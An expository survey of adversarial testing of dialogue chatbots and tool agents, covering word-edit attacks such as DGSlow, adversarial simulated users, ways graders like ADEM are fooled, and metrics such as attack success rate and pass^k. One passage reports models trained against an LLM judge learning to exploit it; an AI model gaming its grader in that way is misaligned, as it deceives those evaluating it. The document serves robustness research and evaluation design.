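# Robustness of dialogue chatbots to an adversarial simulated conversation partner

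## The setting: one party to a conversation attacks the other

Adversarial conversation testing measures how well a chatbot keeps up the quality of its replies when the other party to the conversation makes that difficult. A program called the simulated interlocutor plays the human and searches for messages that draw irrelevant, long-winded, wrong or useless replies from the chatbot under test, called the target chatbot. A message chosen because it draws such replies is an adversarial utterance. Jailbreaking, or coaxing a chatbot into producing forbidden material, is a different aim with its own literature.

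*White-Box Multi-Objective Adversarial Attack on Dialogue Generation* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) includes a minimal example of this setting. Two people, A and B, have been talking about IRC, an old system for group chat over the internet. The target chatbot writes A's lines, working from a description of A as someone who talked a lot on IRC, and a program supplies B's lines. In the recorded conversation, B changes the subject: let's talk about food, what do you like to eat, I love fish. The chatbot answers that it loves fish too, asks for B's favourite kind and lists pasta, steak and fish tacos. The program then resends B's message with "talk" changed to "think" and "love" to "like". The reply still opens with fish, but it now includes "filipino" among the foods. The chatbot also says that it talks a lot on IRC and that learning about it with some other guys is fun, although B's message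 didn't ask about IRC.

### What goes in and what comes out

The target chatbot in that example takes three inputs: A's persona *c* (a few profile sentences, such as the one about IRC), the dialogue history *h* (every earlier message from both sides), and B's newest message *x*. Li and colleagues write the chatbot as a function *f* of these inputs. It outputs A's next line, which is the line the model assigns the highest probability given all three.

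The attacker may swap *x* for an altered message *x′*, and must leave *c* and *h* alone, since nobody in a real conversation can go back and rewrite what both parties have already said. The attack is then a search:

minimise *M*(*r*, *f*(*c*, *h*, *x′*)) subject to *ρ*(*x*, *x′*) > *ε*

*r* is the reference reply, a recorded human answer to the original message, and *M* scores how closely the chatbot's reply matches it. *ρ* measures how much of the original meaning the altered message keeps, and *ε* is the lowest value of *ρ* the tester will accept. Without this minimum, the program could send gibberish, and a poor reply to gibberish is little evidence of a weakness in the chatbot.

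Most of these methods come from work on classifiers, especially image classifiers. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2019) describes an attacker who looks for an image very close to the original that the classifier labels wrongly. For example, adding noise invisible to the eye can make a classifier label a panda as a gibbon. That attacker can change every pixel and needs only one wrong label to succeed. In a conversation, the attacker can change only the newest message, and the earlier turns keep steering the reply towards what the two parties were discussing. Li and colleagues give this as the reason small edits have so little effect on reply accuracy, and it is why their attack, DGSlow, also tries to make replies longer. Chatbots also have many acceptable replies, whereas a classifier has one right label, so a small change to the message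 will often produce just another acceptable reply.

How much of the resistance comes from the conversation history is not entirely clear. In *Do Neural Dialog Systems Use the Conversation History Effectively?*, Sankar, Subramanian and colleagues (2019) trained several chatbots on four collections of conversations, then altered the history at test time. They tracked perplexity, a number that rises as the model assigns less probability to the recorded reply. On Persona Chat, a collection of small talk between people with assigned personas, their transformer (the network design behind today's language models) had a perplexity of 40.78. Shuffling the words inside every message raised it by 0.01. Keeping only the last message of the history raised it by 1.90, and deleting only that message raised it by 1.59. Their recurrent networks, an older design, were more sensitive to the order of messages,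 and reversing it raised their perplexity by 11 to 13 points.

Judging by those numbers, the transformer made little use of anything either party had said, whether early or recent. Small edits would fail against such a model because the exact wording has almost no effect on it, and not because of anchoring. The comparison is loose, because Sankar and colleagues used a transformer of only two layers, Li and colleagues attacked models with extensive pre-training, and perplexity concerns the recorded reply rather than the one the chatbot would write. Still, the explanation Li and colleagues give is plausible but untested in their work, because their ablation experiments vary the search method and leave the history in place.

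The history can also help the attacker, because a bad reply becomes part of it and influences everything after it. Niu and Bansal (2018), in *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, warned that a small mistake in an early turn could grow into a bigger misunderstanding later. A test that restores the recorded history before every turn can't show this effect.

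### Three meanings of "simulated"

The program in the fish conversation changes a line that a person once typed and sends it in again, instead of writing its own. This is edited replay, and its main advantage is control. The original and altered messages follow the same conversation history, so any difference between the two replies comes from the edit, provided the chatbot doesn't pick its words at random. There is also a reference reply to score against.

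Edited replay can't test anything that depends on how the person would have continued. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is MultiWOZ a Solved Task?*, call this problem policy mismatch. In their example, a user wants an Indian restaurant, the original system asks about price, and the user answers that expensive would be great. A new system asks an equally sensible question, which part of town the user prefers, and the replayed user still answers that expensive would be great. The same booking system had a success rate of 85.40% with replayed users from MultiWOZ, a collection of recorded conversations about booking restaurants, hotels, trains and the like, and 91.00% with a simulator that answered what the system had actually asked.

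Mismatch may not explain all of that gap, because simulators can be too easy for the system. In *Is Your Goal-Oriented Dialog Model Performing Really Well?*, Takanobu and colleagues (2020) found a moderate correlation between simulated and human evaluation of such systems, but simulated evaluation overestimated performance by a wide margin.

The mismatch gets worse as chatbots do more. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) used recorded sessions between developers and coding agents, which are language models that edit and run code. If a developer scolded the original agent for committing a change too early, that message no longer makes sense when a new agent waits. One simulator in the comparison could choose when to send each recorded message but had to keep the recorded content and order. In 96.1% of its replays, it used at least one turn just to accept what the agent had done or tell it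 to carry on.

In live simulation, a language model plays the user throughout the conversation. The tester gives it a goal and instructions, and it writes each message based on the conversation so far, until it ends the conversation. This lets testers see whether the chatbot asks for a missing detail, recovers from a misunderstanding or finishes the job, none of which a single reply reveals. Benchmarks that send several user messages written in advance fall between replay and live simulation. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting conversations as unnatural and shallow.

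Simulating the partner gives up the control of edited replay, though. There is no reference reply, and two runs diverge within a turn or two, so it is hard to attribute a failure to any one phrase. The language model may also imitate a person poorly. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) lists possible faults that include approving broken work, stating every requirement at the outset and stopping too early. Results also depend on which model plays the person. In *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025), assistants performed worse with a model specially trained to write like a user than with the general-purpose GPT-4o.

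Optimised simulation adds a search to live simulation. *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) describes one such system, StressSim. Its optimiser runs whole conversations, records which parts of the task the chatbot failed, rewrites the simulated person's instructions to target those failures, and keeps the versions that reduce the chatbot's performance most. This tests something narrower than live simulation does, namely whether there is a plausible conversation in which this particular chatbot fails. It doesn't measure how often real users would have that conversation, and if the search finds no failure, more attempts might still find one.

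The conversations found by an adversarial search are also largely specific to the chatbot it was run against. Instructions that Sharma and colleagues optimised against two smaller models had no measurable effect on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, while instructions optimised against GPT-5.6 Sol itself sharply reduced its reliability. A fair comparison of two chatbots therefore seems to require a new search for each, with the same budget.

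### Access, length, aim and motive

A tester must first decide what the attacker knows about the model. Xu and colleagues define white-box access as access to the model's architecture, weights and gradients. The gradients matter most in practice because they indicate how much each word of the message affects the output, so the search can directly target the words that affect it most. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and observe outputs, and must find those words by trial and error. With grey-box access, the attacker needs full access only to train a generator of adversarial inputs.

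White-box tests are more severe, but black-box tests are closer to the position of anyone facing a commercial assistant, since companies seldom publish the weights. Attackers can work around this through transfer, crafting messages against an open model in the hope that they also work on a closed one. Some test messages can be prepared without access to any model. Niu and Bansal, for example, swapped neighbouring words by rule, turning "I don't want you to go" into "I don't want to you go", regardless of which chatbot they were testing.

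The tester also decides how much of the conversation the attacker controls. To attack a single turn, the tester searches for a sentence. Cheng, Wei and Hsieh (2019) argued in *Evaluating and Enhancing the Robustness of Dialogue Systems* that this doesn't work for a whole conversation, because each side's input depends on the other's output and the attacker can't know in advance what it will be replying to. They searched instead for an adversarial agent that could respond to whatever the chatbot said, and so defined a chatbot's robustness as its worst-case score against any feasible partner. No experiment can establish this score, since each tries only a finite number of partners. Whole conversations also take more resources to test. Li and colleagues capped their single-message search at 2,000 queries, while Sharma and colleagues used 20 conversations per task.

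Attacks also differ in their aim. Xu and colleagues separate non-targeted attacks, where any wrong output will do, from targeted ones, where the attacker wants a specific wrong output. The fish conversation is non-targeted, because the program was searching for any worse reply. Cheng, Wei and Hsieh supply a targeted case. Their chatbots bargain over books, hats and balls, and each side has its own private values for the items. One of their attacks looks for a sentence that gets the target to issue the marker that closes the bargaining when it is ready to accept a bad split. If the conversation has a practical purpose, the attacker can also aim to make the task fail, for example by getting the chatbot to book a train ticket for the wrong day, however courteous its replies are. A tester has to check both the replies and the ticket to catch this failure as well as a chatbot that rambles for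 ten turns before booking correctly.

Motive sounds like a matter of storytelling, but it changes the rules. The bargaining attacker of Cheng, Wei and Hsieh is a cheat, and gains what the target loses. Against their attacks, the average lead of a negotiation chatbot over its opponent went from 2.68 points to −5.76, on a scale from −10 to 10. (They had the attacker always take exactly what the target left over, so that every negotiation ended in a deal. A real cheat would run the risk of asking too much and getting nothing.)

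By contrast, the simulated users in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (Shim, Song and colleagues, 2025) are difficult but honestly want to book a train. One asks for a window seat that the booking system can't reserve, another asks for travel tips in the middle of a purchase, another loses his temper, and another types only "Book train, 2". Sharma and colleagues likewise describe their optimised user as someone who may be hard to deal with but is neither malicious nor attempting a jailbreak.

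A simulated partner that plays a malicious user may lie and withhold information. One that stands in for a sincere user must satisfy goal preservation, which means it keeps pursuing its original goal and supplies whatever the task requires. If it never gives the date of travel, the chatbot is not at fault for failing to book the ticket. The two kinds of partner also call for different measures of failure. A malicious user can try a hundred times and needs only one success, so even a rare weakness is serious. For sincere but awkward users, the relevant measure is how many fail to get a ticket.

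DGSlow falls between the two. A user with no hostile intent might have written "I like fish" instead of "I love fish", but the attack needed the model's gradients to find that changing this word would be effective. The attack doesn't measure how often such users happen to write phrasings like this.

### The chatbots under test

Until about 2023, edited replay usually targeted persona chatbots. These only make small talk in character, so an attack can damage nothing but their replies. The models are open, which makes white-box attacks easy to run. Li and colleagues attacked three persona chatbots, built from small versions of the pre-trained models DialoGPT, BART and T5. The chatbots' replies to unaltered messages averaged between 11 and 16 tokens (words or pieces of words).

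Unlike a chatbot that only converses, a tool-calling task agent interprets a request, sends commands to a booking or ordering system, and reports the results. Shim and colleagues tested theirs on MultiWOZ bookings and on τ-bench, a benchmark of airline and retail customer service, and counted a conversation as a success only if the final database matched the correct one exactly. Such an agent's mistakes can last beyond the conversation, since a booking cancelled in error stays cancelled. The simulated person also controls a smaller share of the model's context, which includes command results as well as messages. Whether that makes a task agent more robust probably depends on whether the failure began with the person's wording or with a command the agent should never have sent.

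Today's general assistants have no single task and often no database to check. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 plays every user. It follows a persona and a hidden adversarial goal for at most six turns, and its instructions are the same whichever assistant it talks to, which keeps the comparison even. But each scenario is run only once with each assistant, so there is no way to tell how much a second conversation would have differed.

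The choice of user can affect results as much as the choice of assistant. When Kim and colleagues ranked five language models as coding agents, which model came first depended on how the users specified and developed their requests. So a result on a small persona chatbot from 2023 is weak evidence about a current assistant, and a result on a current assistant may hold for only one sort of user.

In 2018 Niu and Bansal tested rule-based edits and paraphrases on sequence-to-sequence chatbots, which are networks that turn one string of words into another. One of the tasks was technical support for the Ubuntu operating system. A year later Sankar and colleagues scrambled the conversation histories given to similar chatbots, and Cheng, Wei and Hsieh built attackers that responded to the chatbot's messages. Takanobu and colleagues in 2020, and Cheng, Li and colleagues in 2022, argued for judging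 whole conversations rather than recorded turns, though neither group studied attacks. In 2023 Li and colleagues returned to single-message attacks, this time with gradients and pre-trained models. By 2025 language models could play a customer convincingly enough for Shim and colleagues to design four kinds of difficult customer by hand, and in October 2026 Sharma and colleagues used an optimiser to design them. That November, Zhou and colleagues and Kim and colleagues published papers testing the simulated users themselves.

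## Deciding what counts as a worse reply

An attack has worked only if the chatbot's reply got worse, so the tester needs a way to tell a worse reply from a different one. This is hard because most messages have many good answers. Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Re-evaluating ADEM*, give the example of someone who asks "Do you want to watch a movie today?" Sensible answers include "Sure, Avengers infinity war is out", "I didn't finish my assignment" and "Yeah, but will it rain tonight?", and no two share a word. If the person in the recorded conversation asked about rain, a chatbot that mentions its assignment has given a good reply that looks nothing like the reference reply.

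### Scores that count shared words

Li and colleagues measured damage by distance from the reference reply, using the scores BLEU, ROUGE-L and METEOR. BLEU and METEOR come from machine translation, and ROUGE-L comes from automatic summarisation. Good outputs in both fields resemble one another much more than good replies in dialogue do.

BLEU computes the share of single words in the reply that also occur in the reference, does the same for runs of two, three and four words, and takes the geometric mean of the four shares. It also lowers the score of replies shorter than the reference. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed, and compares its length with the length of each text. METEOR pairs up the words of the two texts, accepting synonyms and different forms of a word as well as exact matches. It gives more weight to the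 share of the reference's words that are matched than to the share of the reply's words that are matched.

Take the question about rain as the reference. The table scores the assignment reply and two invented ones, ignoring punctuation.

| Reply | BLEU | ROUGE-L | METEOR | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I didn't finish my assignment. | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Yeah, but will it rain popcorn? | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
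| Yeah, but will it rain tonight? I don't want to get wet. | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.66 |

The popcorn reply shares five of its six words with the reference, along with four of its five word pairs, three of its four triples and two of its three four-word runs. Multiplying these fractions gives one third, and the fourth root of that is the score, 0.76. This is a high score for a silly reply, when a good one scores zero.

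The reply about getting wet repeats the reference word for word and then gives a reason, but its BLEU score is only 0.42 because the extra words dilute the matches. An attack like DGSlow is designed to make replies longer, so some of the fall in BLEU would come from the added length alone, whether the added words were rambling or useful.

Sai and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Liu and colleagues, which found that overlap scores correlate poorly with human judgement on both Twitter chat and Ubuntu technical support. These scores also have little room to fall. The chatbots that Li and colleagues attacked had average BLEU scores between 7.73 and 18.44, on a scale of 0 to 100, before anyone altered a message.

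The scores are of some use when a tester averages them over many replies. The reference stays the same before and after the edit, and a good reply worded differently from the reference is about as likely to appear before the edit as after it, so much of the error cancels out. A large fall in the average is therefore some evidence that the edit made the replies worse, though a single reply's score is very weak evidence.

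### What an attack success rate counts

An attack success rate is built from single replies. In the DGSlow paper, an attack succeeds if it meets two conditions:

cos(*x*, *x′*) > 0.7 and *M*(before) − *M*(after) > 0

The first condition compares the original and edited messages. A sentence encoder turns each into a list of numbers, and the cosine similarity of the two lists is 1 when they point in the same direction. In the second condition, *M* is the mean of BLEU, ROUGE-L and METEOR. The threshold is 0, so any fall in *M* counts as a success.

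Here are invented values of *M*, out of 100, for ten replies.

| Reply | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 12.0 | 9.5 | 20.1 | 7.4 | 15.0 | 11.2 | 8.8 | 18.3 | 6.0 | 10.7 |
| After | 11.6 | 9.2 | 19.5 | 7.2 | 14.5 | 10.9 | 8.3 | 17.9 | 7.5 | 11.9 |

Eight of the ten replies scored lower, so the attack success rate is 80%. The average score fell from 11.90 to 11.85, a difference nobody reading the replies would notice. With a threshold of one point instead of zero, the success rate would be 0%.

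The opposite mistake is also possible. The reply about the assignment already scored 0, and its score can't go lower, so the attack would count as a failure even if it turned that reply into gibberish.

Something close to the invented case occurs in the published results. DGSlow had a success rate of 69.81% against the chatbot DialoGPT on one collection of conversations, while average BLEU went from 9.24 to 8.93. An older attack that Li and colleagues ran for comparison, called UAT, succeeded 53.33% of the time against the same chatbot on Persona Chat. Yet the mean of the three scores was 26.6 without the attack and 26.7 with it. (The figures without an attack may come from a different sample of conversations, so this comparison is approximate.)

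A success rate of 53% is about what one would expect if the edits did no harm. Any change of wording can lead the chatbot to a different reply, and a different reply of the same quality is roughly as likely to score lower as higher. Searching over several edits raises the rate further. If each harmless edit has an even chance of lowering the score and the attacker can try five independent ones, at least one will lower it 97% of the time. This effect is probably weaker for DGSlow, which chose its edits by the length of the reply and the probability of the reference reply rather than by the three scores, but I would not expect it to vanish.

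The remedy is a control group of random harmless edits. The tester picks the words and their replacements at random, but changes the same number of words as the attack, requires the same similarity to the original, allows the same number of tries, and selects among the results in the same way. If the attack succeeds 80% of the time and the control 70%, only the 10-point difference is evidence that the attack found a weakness. Li and colleagues have no such control. The closest they have is a version of their attack that picks at random among candidate edits, and it succeeded between 30% and 61% of the time against the chatbot BART, depending on the collection. That version still used gradients to decide which words to change, so the success rate of truly random edits remains unknown.

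An edit can pass the similarity threshold of 0.7 and still change the question, for instance by altering a number or dropping a "not". A chatbot that answers the new question correctly then scores lower, because its reply is compared with a reference reply to the original question.

### Graders trained to score replies

An alternative to measuring word overlap is to train a model to grade replies as people do. In 2017, Lowe and colleagues introduced ADEM, a neural network that takes the conversation, a reference reply and the chatbot's reply, and scores the chatbot's reply from 1 to 5. Its scores correlated with human ratings much better than BLEU scores did. Sai and colleagues then tried to manipulate ADEM's scores, using Twitter conversations whose human replies people had rated 4 or higher.

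ADEM gave those human replies an average of 2.75, and gave the same average when their word order was reversed. Replies that repeated the conversation so far averaged 3.03. The sentence "fantastic! how are you?" scored higher than the human reply in 86.93% of conversations. Sai and colleagues then searched a database of 470,000 tweets for the replies ADEM would score highest. ADEM gave its top choices an average of 3.93, while human annotators gave a sample of them an average of 1.9.

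ADEM's formula is part of the problem. For a given conversation and reference, it turns the reply into a list of numbers, multiplies each by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A reply whose numbers happen to produce a high total scores well regardless of its meaning.

Later graders don't use a reference reply. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *An Adversarially-Learned Turing Test for Dialog Generation Models*, trained a grader to tell human replies from machine-written ones, and trained a second model to write replies that would fool it. Early on, the grader accepted mock-biblical nonsense as a human answer to "Why does anything exist?" After many rounds of training on such replies, its accuracy against the attacker that fooled it most often was 0.853, compared with 0.518 for a grader trained in the ordinary way. Its accuracy on varied replies from GPT-3 was still only 0.626. Even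 a perfect grader of this kind would measure the wrong thing today, since human replies can ramble and a machine-written reply may well be better.

In *Measuring the Robustness of Reference-Free Dialogue Evaluation Systems*, Vasselli, Nohejl and Watanabe (2025) built a benchmark to test such graders. They took 160 conversations from two collections, DailyDialog (short everyday exchanges) and Topical-Chat (longer ones that draw on supplied facts), and used rules to generate up to 20 bad replies for each. Some are the human reply with a speaker tag such as "teacher:" added in front. Others are stock phrases that ignore the conversation, ungrammatical versions of the human reply, or repetitions of something already in the context. A grader passes only if it scores the human reply strictly higher than the bad one.

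UniEval, a small model trained to grade dialogue, failed on 76% of the repetitions in DailyDialog but on only 4% in Topical-Chat. This is a serious fault for robustness testing because repetition is one effect of a successful attack. A tester who relied on UniEval for short conversations could record a repetitive reply as an improvement.

A grader's agreement with people was a poor guide to how hard it was to fool. When Vasselli and colleagues asked GPT-4o to mark replies from 1 to 5, its marks had a correlation of 0.562 with human ratings on DailyDialog, and speaker tags fooled it 27% of the time. When they instead averaged the five possible marks, weighted by the probability the model gave each, the correlation fell slightly to 0.526, but the tags fooled it only 3% of the time. Whole-number marks often tie, and a tie counts as a failure, which seems harsh in some cases. One of the "ungrammatical"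 replies is just the human reply without its punctuation, so giving both the same mark is not a serious mistake.

### Language models as judges

In that experiment, GPT-4o was an LLM judge, a language model that grades replies according to written instructions. Such judges now do much of the grading of whole conversations, and how closely their grades match people's depends heavily on the grading task.

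*Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a benchmark for spoken assistants, supplies written criteria for each item. Across six judge models, agreement with human graders ranged from 0.77 to 0.87 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was lower on broader questions. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a test of agents that call tools over several turns, kappa was 0.68 for whether the agent had completed the task and 0.53 across five aspects of dialogue quality. *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026), which tests coding agents in conversation, reports 0.70 for naturalness and 0.51 for coherence.

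Low agreement with human raters doesn't always mean the judge is poor, because people also disagree about quality. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people graded each turn independently, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the data. On that quarter, the judge's agreement with them was 0.63 on a graded scale and 0.93 on a yes-or-no scale. Disagreement was even greater in *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* (2026), which concerns practice interviews for medical students. Pairs of human raters showed almost no agreement on naturalness, fluency or coherence, so a judge had no stable human rating to match. These quality ratings cover only 12 dialogues. A checklist of clinical points worked better, at least in the stations where the student only had to talk to a patient.

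Kappa can also be misleading when nearly all replies get similar marks. In *ES-MemEval* (2026), a benchmark for emotional support, kappa for one chatbot was only 0.19, although the judge and humans gave identical marks in 86.7% of cases. Nearly all the replies had received high marks, so the graders would have agreed most of the time by chance. A tester who checks a judge on ordinary replies from a good chatbot will have the same problem. To test whether the judge recognises damage, the sample has to include damaged replies.

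Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RankJudge*, supply the damage themselves. They had GPT-5.5 write pairs of conversations about the same document, with a single flaw in one turn of one conversation. The seven kinds of flaw make a useful list of what "worse" can mean over several turns:

- contradicting an earlier answer
- evading the question
- burying the answer in a muddle
- inventing an answer the document doesn't contain
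- forgetting an earlier instruction
- failing to ask what an ambiguous question meant
- refusing a question the document does answer

A judge gets credit only if it picks the better conversation, finds the flawed turn and names the flaw. Requiring all three guards against lucky guesses, which are likely with only two conversations to choose from.

Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first among 21 judges. The weakest judges overused the label "evasion" by as much as 41.6 percentage points, so their explanations would be little help to anyone repairing a chatbot. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked below the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6, and none of four rewritten prompts closed the gap. When Opus 4.7 wrote the conversations instead of GPT-5.5, Opus rose from 11th to 3rd and GPT-5.5 fell from 2nd to 7th, while the other 19 judges hardly moved. Tang and colleagues call this self-preference, but the same model had written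 both conversations in each pair, so a judge may instead find it easier to spot the kinds of flaws it would write itself. In either case, the judge should not be the model that plays the user or the one under test.

Judges are more dependable at comparing systems than at scoring single conversations. The coherence judge in *Dialogue SWE-Bench* had a kappa of 0.51 but ordered pairs of systems as people did 84.3% of the time. In *MindEval* (2025), a benchmark for mental health support, changing the judge left the ranking of systems much the same but shifted the scores. A fall from 8 to 6 therefore means something only if the same judge gave both scores and its errors are the same with and without the attack. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of multi-turn evaluation, cites work in which a judge's reliability drifted over successive adversarial rounds. A judge that favours long replies could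 also give extra marks to a chatbot that has started to ramble.

An attacker that searches for conversations with low marks from a judge could find ones where the chatbot's replies are fine but the judge marks them wrongly. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) includes examples of models that learned to exploit the judge whose marks they were trained on. Even the strongest judge tested there, Claude Opus 4.5, had correlations with human ratings of only 0.34 for intention and 0.35 for style. A second judge that took no part in the search, or a person, should grade the final conversations.

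### Tasks with a result that software can check

Much of this difficulty disappears for a chatbot that books or cancels things, because the tester can check what it did. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) wrote each customer's instructions so that the shop's or airline's rules allow exactly one correct outcome. In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The database must show the bottle returned and no other change, and the chatbot's messages must include the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The reward is 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise, regardless of how the messages are phrased.

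This check can pass a bad conversation. Yao and colleagues point out that a chatbot might return the item without asking the customer to confirm, which breaks the shop's rules but leaves the database correct. A chatbot that does nothing also passes if the correct outcome is to change nothing. Other benchmarks check more than the end state. According to *When Interfaces Speak* (2026), ToolSandbox checks for milestones along the way and for forbidden events, and AppWorld tests for unintended changes.

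The check can also fail a chatbot that did nothing wrong. When Yao and colleagues read 40 failures by GPT-4o, they traced 4 to typos or ambiguities in the customer's instructions. A difficult simulated user creates more chances for such errors, so someone has to read a sample of the failures before blaming the chatbot.

None of this measures courtesy or clarity, and a chatbot can converse well without completing its task. *ToolTurns* found a correlation of only 0.23 between models' rankings by dialogue quality and their rankings by completed tasks.

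### How often the chatbot succeeds: pass@k and pass^k

One successful conversation doesn't show that the next will succeed, because the simulated user will phrase things differently. Testers therefore run each task several times and summarise the results with two measures. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k, which Yao and colleagues introduced, is the chance that all *k* succeed. Pass@k suits jobs like programming, where someone can test several attempts and keep the one that works. Pass^k is better for customer service, because each customer gets one attempt and the company wants that attempt to succeed every time.

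Suppose the tester runs a task *n* times and *c* of the runs succeed. Write C(*n*, *k*) for the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. Of these choices, C(*c*, *k*) contain only successes, so the share of choices in which every run succeeds is

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

A choice without any success must come entirely from the *n* − *c* failures. There are C(*n* − *c*, *k*) of those, which gives

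pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

The tester works out both for each task and averages over tasks.

If four of five runs succeed and *k* = 4, there are five ways to choose four runs, each leaving out one. Only the choice that leaves out the failed run contains all successes, so pass^4 is 1/5, or 0.2. Every choice includes at least one success, so pass@4 is 1. The same five conversations therefore score 0.2 or 1 depending on the metric, and the plain success rate, 0.8, lies between them.

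If the true chance of success is *p*, the counting formula gives *p*⁴ on average. Raising the observed success rate to the fourth power, which gives 0.41 here, overestimates *p*⁴ on average. The counting formula is coarse when there are few runs. With five runs and *k* = 4, a task can score only 0, 0.2 or 1, and a single failure lowers its score from 1 to 0.2. Sharma and colleagues used these settings with 50 tasks per benchmark, so one such failure lowers the benchmark's average by 0.016.

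Pass^k also combines two weaknesses: succeeding at a task only some of the time and failing it every time. GPT-4o completed 61.2% of the retail tasks in τ-bench on average, and its pass^8 was about 25%. If every task had the same 61.2% chance of success, pass^8 would be only about 2%. The actual figure is higher because the chatbot nearly always succeeds at some tasks and hardly ever at others. To find out whether a difficult user made the chatbot less reliable, the tester has to run the same tasks with an ordinary user and compare the results, including those for tasks the chatbot fails every time even with the ordinary user.

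For a malicious user who gets *k* tries and needs the chatbot to fail only once, the relevant number is 1 − pass^k, which is 0.8 in the worked example.

### Choosing a measure

For a persona chatbot, the best measure is a direct comparison. Human graders, or a judge whose verdicts on damaged replies humans have checked, compare the replies to the original and edited messages side by side without knowing which is which. The order is swapped half the time. Graders should also see the message that each reply answers, in case the edit changed its meaning. They grade replies to the random harmless edits described above in the same way. The tester should report length separately, because a longer reply may be better or worse. The tester can also report overlap scores, which are easy to compute, provided the report gives the average fall and not just a success rate.

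For a task agent, testers need to check the final database state, the information given to the customer against what they asked for, and the agent's actions against a list of those it must never take, with pass^k to show reliability. The control is a cooperative user with the same goals and the same number of runs. Testers also need a rule for conversations in which the simulated user makes a mistake, such as never stating the date of travel. Sharma and colleagues discard these conversations and try again, up to 15 times per task. This is fair to the chatbot when it didn't cause the mistake, but a confusing reply can also lead the user into one, and discarding that conversation hides a failure. Testers should therefore report the share of conversations discarded beside the score, for both the difficult and the cooperative user.

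The best approach for a general assistant is to write yes-or-no criteria for each scenario before running it, such as whether the assistant followed a limit set in the user's first message. A judge model from a different family than both the assistant and the simulated user then applies the criteria, and people regrade a sample that includes conversations with the difficult user. An ordinary user with the same request serves as the control, and each scenario needs several runs with each user.

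## Changing a few words in one message

The smallest attack on a conversation changes only a few words in one message. It can expose two opposite faults. A chatbot is over-sensitive if the substance of its reply changes after an edit that preserves the message's meaning, and over-stable if its reply stays the same after an edit that changes the meaning. A tester who tries only edits that preserve the meaning will miss over-stability and may mistake it for robustness, since rewording a message doesn't affect a chatbot that ignores it.

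### Edits that should and should not change the reply

Niu and Bansal tested for both faults in 2018. Five of their edits should leave the reply unchanged: swapping neighbouring words, dropping common words ("Ben ate carrot"), replacing words with paraphrases ("She purchased a bicycle"), inserting grammar errors, and rewriting whole sentences with a neural network. Two other edits should change the reply: negating the first verb, and replacing a word with its opposite ("You need to uninstall Ubuntu").

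One of their targets was VHRED, a recurrent network trained on Ubuntu support chats. They scored its replies out of 100 by their overlap in technical words with the reference reply, counting verbs such as "install" and nouns such as "root" separately. They also measured the cosine similarity between the replies before and after each edit.

| Edit | Verb score | Noun score | Similarity of replies |
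|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.94 | 3.52 | – |
| Neighbouring words swapped | 6.10 | 3.42 | 0.71 |
| Common words dropped | 5.49 | 3.44 | 0.50 |
| Words paraphrased | 5.38 | 3.18 | 0.58 |
| Grammar errors | 5.60 | 3.09 | 0.58 |
| Sentences rewritten | 4.25 | 2.48 | 0.40 |
| "Not" added | 6.06 | 3.42 | 0.69 |
| Opposite word | 5.85 | 3.56 | 0.66 |

Rewriting whole sentences did the most damage, cutting both scores by more than a quarter. Some of that drop may be due to flawed rewrites. In one example, "It's not needed unless it is" became "It's not necessary until it is", which means something else. Human raters gave a sample of the rewritten sentences an average of 3.26 out of 5, and Niu and Bansal acknowledge that some had lost information.

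The effect of the other harmless edits depended on the chatbot. Swapping neighbouring words did not clearly harm VHRED, but it lowered both scores of a second chatbot, which Niu and Bansal had trained with reinforcement learning. Dropping common words lowered one of the second chatbot's scores and raised the other.

Adding "not" or an opposite made no significant difference to either score, and Niu and Bansal concluded that the chatbots were ignoring the change of meaning. However, the last column of the table shows that VHRED's replies did change after a "not", about as much as they changed after a harmless swap of neighbouring words. Shared technical words are also a weak test of over-stability, because a good answer to someone who wants to uninstall Ubuntu will still mention Ubuntu.

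Their second task gives clearer evidence. Two copies of a chatbot called DynoNet each hold a private list and must find the one entry that appears on both. They can send messages or guess an entry, and each sees the other's guesses. Normally they succeeded 94% of the time, in about 16 turns. When Niu and Bansal replaced every word of the messages with random words, the pair still succeeded 82% of the time, in about 23 turns. When every word except the names of items on the lists was random, they succeeded 95% of the time. The chatbots were using the names and the guesses and ignoring the rest of the conversation, which the normal success rate alone would not have shown.

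### Searching for one chosen reply

Between 2018 and 2020, other researchers attempted a harder task. They chose a reply in advance and searched for any message that would make the chatbot give it, whether or not the message resembled something a user had written.

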